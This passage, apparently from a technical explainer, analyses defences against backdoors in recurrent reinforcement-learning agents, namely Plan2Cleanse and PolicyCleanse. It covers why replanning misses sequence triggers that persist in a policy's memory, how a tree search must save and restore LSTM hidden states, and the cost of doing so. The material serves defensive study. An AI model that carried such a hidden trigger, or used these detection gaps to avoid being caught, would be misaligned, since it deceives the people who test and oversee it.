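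Replanning has two weaknesses against sequence triggers. It checks one opponent move at a time, but a move in a trigger can also be common in ordinary play. In the tank's toy trigger, half of the readings are in the middle band, so a check on single readings would start the planner during much of normal operation. The check also requires the opponent's actual move. A real robot can't see the commands its opponent sends to its own joints and would have to estimate them from the opponent's movements.

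The other weakness is that the trigger's effects may persist. Replacing the policy's actions doesn't stop the opponent from completing the trigger, so a recurrent policy may still store it. Once the opponent behaves normally again, the planner switches off and the policy could start losing. Chen and colleagues argue that it is safe to return control when the system is back to normal, but they check the opponent's move and not the policy's memory.

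Each replanned action in the robot contests requires 500 simulations of four steps each, or 2,000 steps in total. A robot that chose 20 actions per second would need a simulator that runs 40,000 steps per second. The phone network needs only 50 simulated steps, which took an average of 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer. A tank controller has ten seconds for each decision, so the time limit would hardly matter.

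### Restoring the policy's memory

A tree search repeatedly returns to an earlier situation to try another action. If the suspect policy is recurrent, the search must also restore the policy's hidden state each time, or it can go wrong in two ways.

The tank's toy trigger is middle, high, high, middle. A tester might simulate the first three readings and then return to the start. If the simulator resets the water but not the controller's memory, the count of matched steps is still 3. A single middle reading then sets off the backdoor, and the search records that reading as the whole trigger. Replaying that reading alone on a freshly started controller would expose the mistake.

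Clearing the memory at every return causes a different error. If the tester goes back to the point after middle and high, the count should be 2, but clearing the memory resets it to 0. Adding high and middle then doesn't trigger the backdoor, so the search rejects the correct sequence. Replaying the successful candidates won't correct this, because the rejected sequence isn't among them.

Saving the hidden state at every node solves both problems and takes little memory. The backdoored agents in the PolicyCleanse experiments had two LSTM layers with 128 units each. Their state is 512 numbers, or about two kilobytes, so 10,000 saved states would take about 20 megabytes. The tester could instead replay every sequence from the start, but this would roughly double the simulation work if the search returned equally often to every depth, and the simulator would have to repeat all its random events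 exactly.

Chen and colleagues don't say whether they used either method. They treat each node as a state of the environment and argue from the Markov property that a search can begin at any node. That argument again holds only if the state includes the policy's memory. BACKDOORL normally produces LSTM agents, but the paper doesn't specify the networks used for the robots.

The high detection rates suggest that any error in handling the agents' memory wasn't serious in these tests. The code may have restored the hidden state correctly, or the agents may have reacted to unusual poses visible in a single observation, in which case their memory hardly mattered for detecting the trigger. Testing an agent that needs its memory, with and without restoring the hidden state, would distinguish these explanations.

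PolicyCleanse avoids the problem by playing each practice game from the start, but its searching opponent has no memory. Suppose such an opponent controls the tank's level and sees only the current reading. To produce the toy trigger, it must respond to the same high reading in two different ways, first by staying at that level and then by leaving it. It can do this by chance but can't learn to do it reliably. Plan2Cleanse doesn't have this limitation because it chooses moves by their place in the sequence.

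Restoring memory could take much more computation for a policy that runs on someone else's server. Chen and colleagues designed Plan2Cleanse for policies that reveal only their actions, and the server might not let the defender save or copy the hidden state. The defender would then have to feed the policy its entire history again before each simulation. For a tank controller at the end of a day, 500 simulations would require about 4.3 million policy steps to replace a single action.
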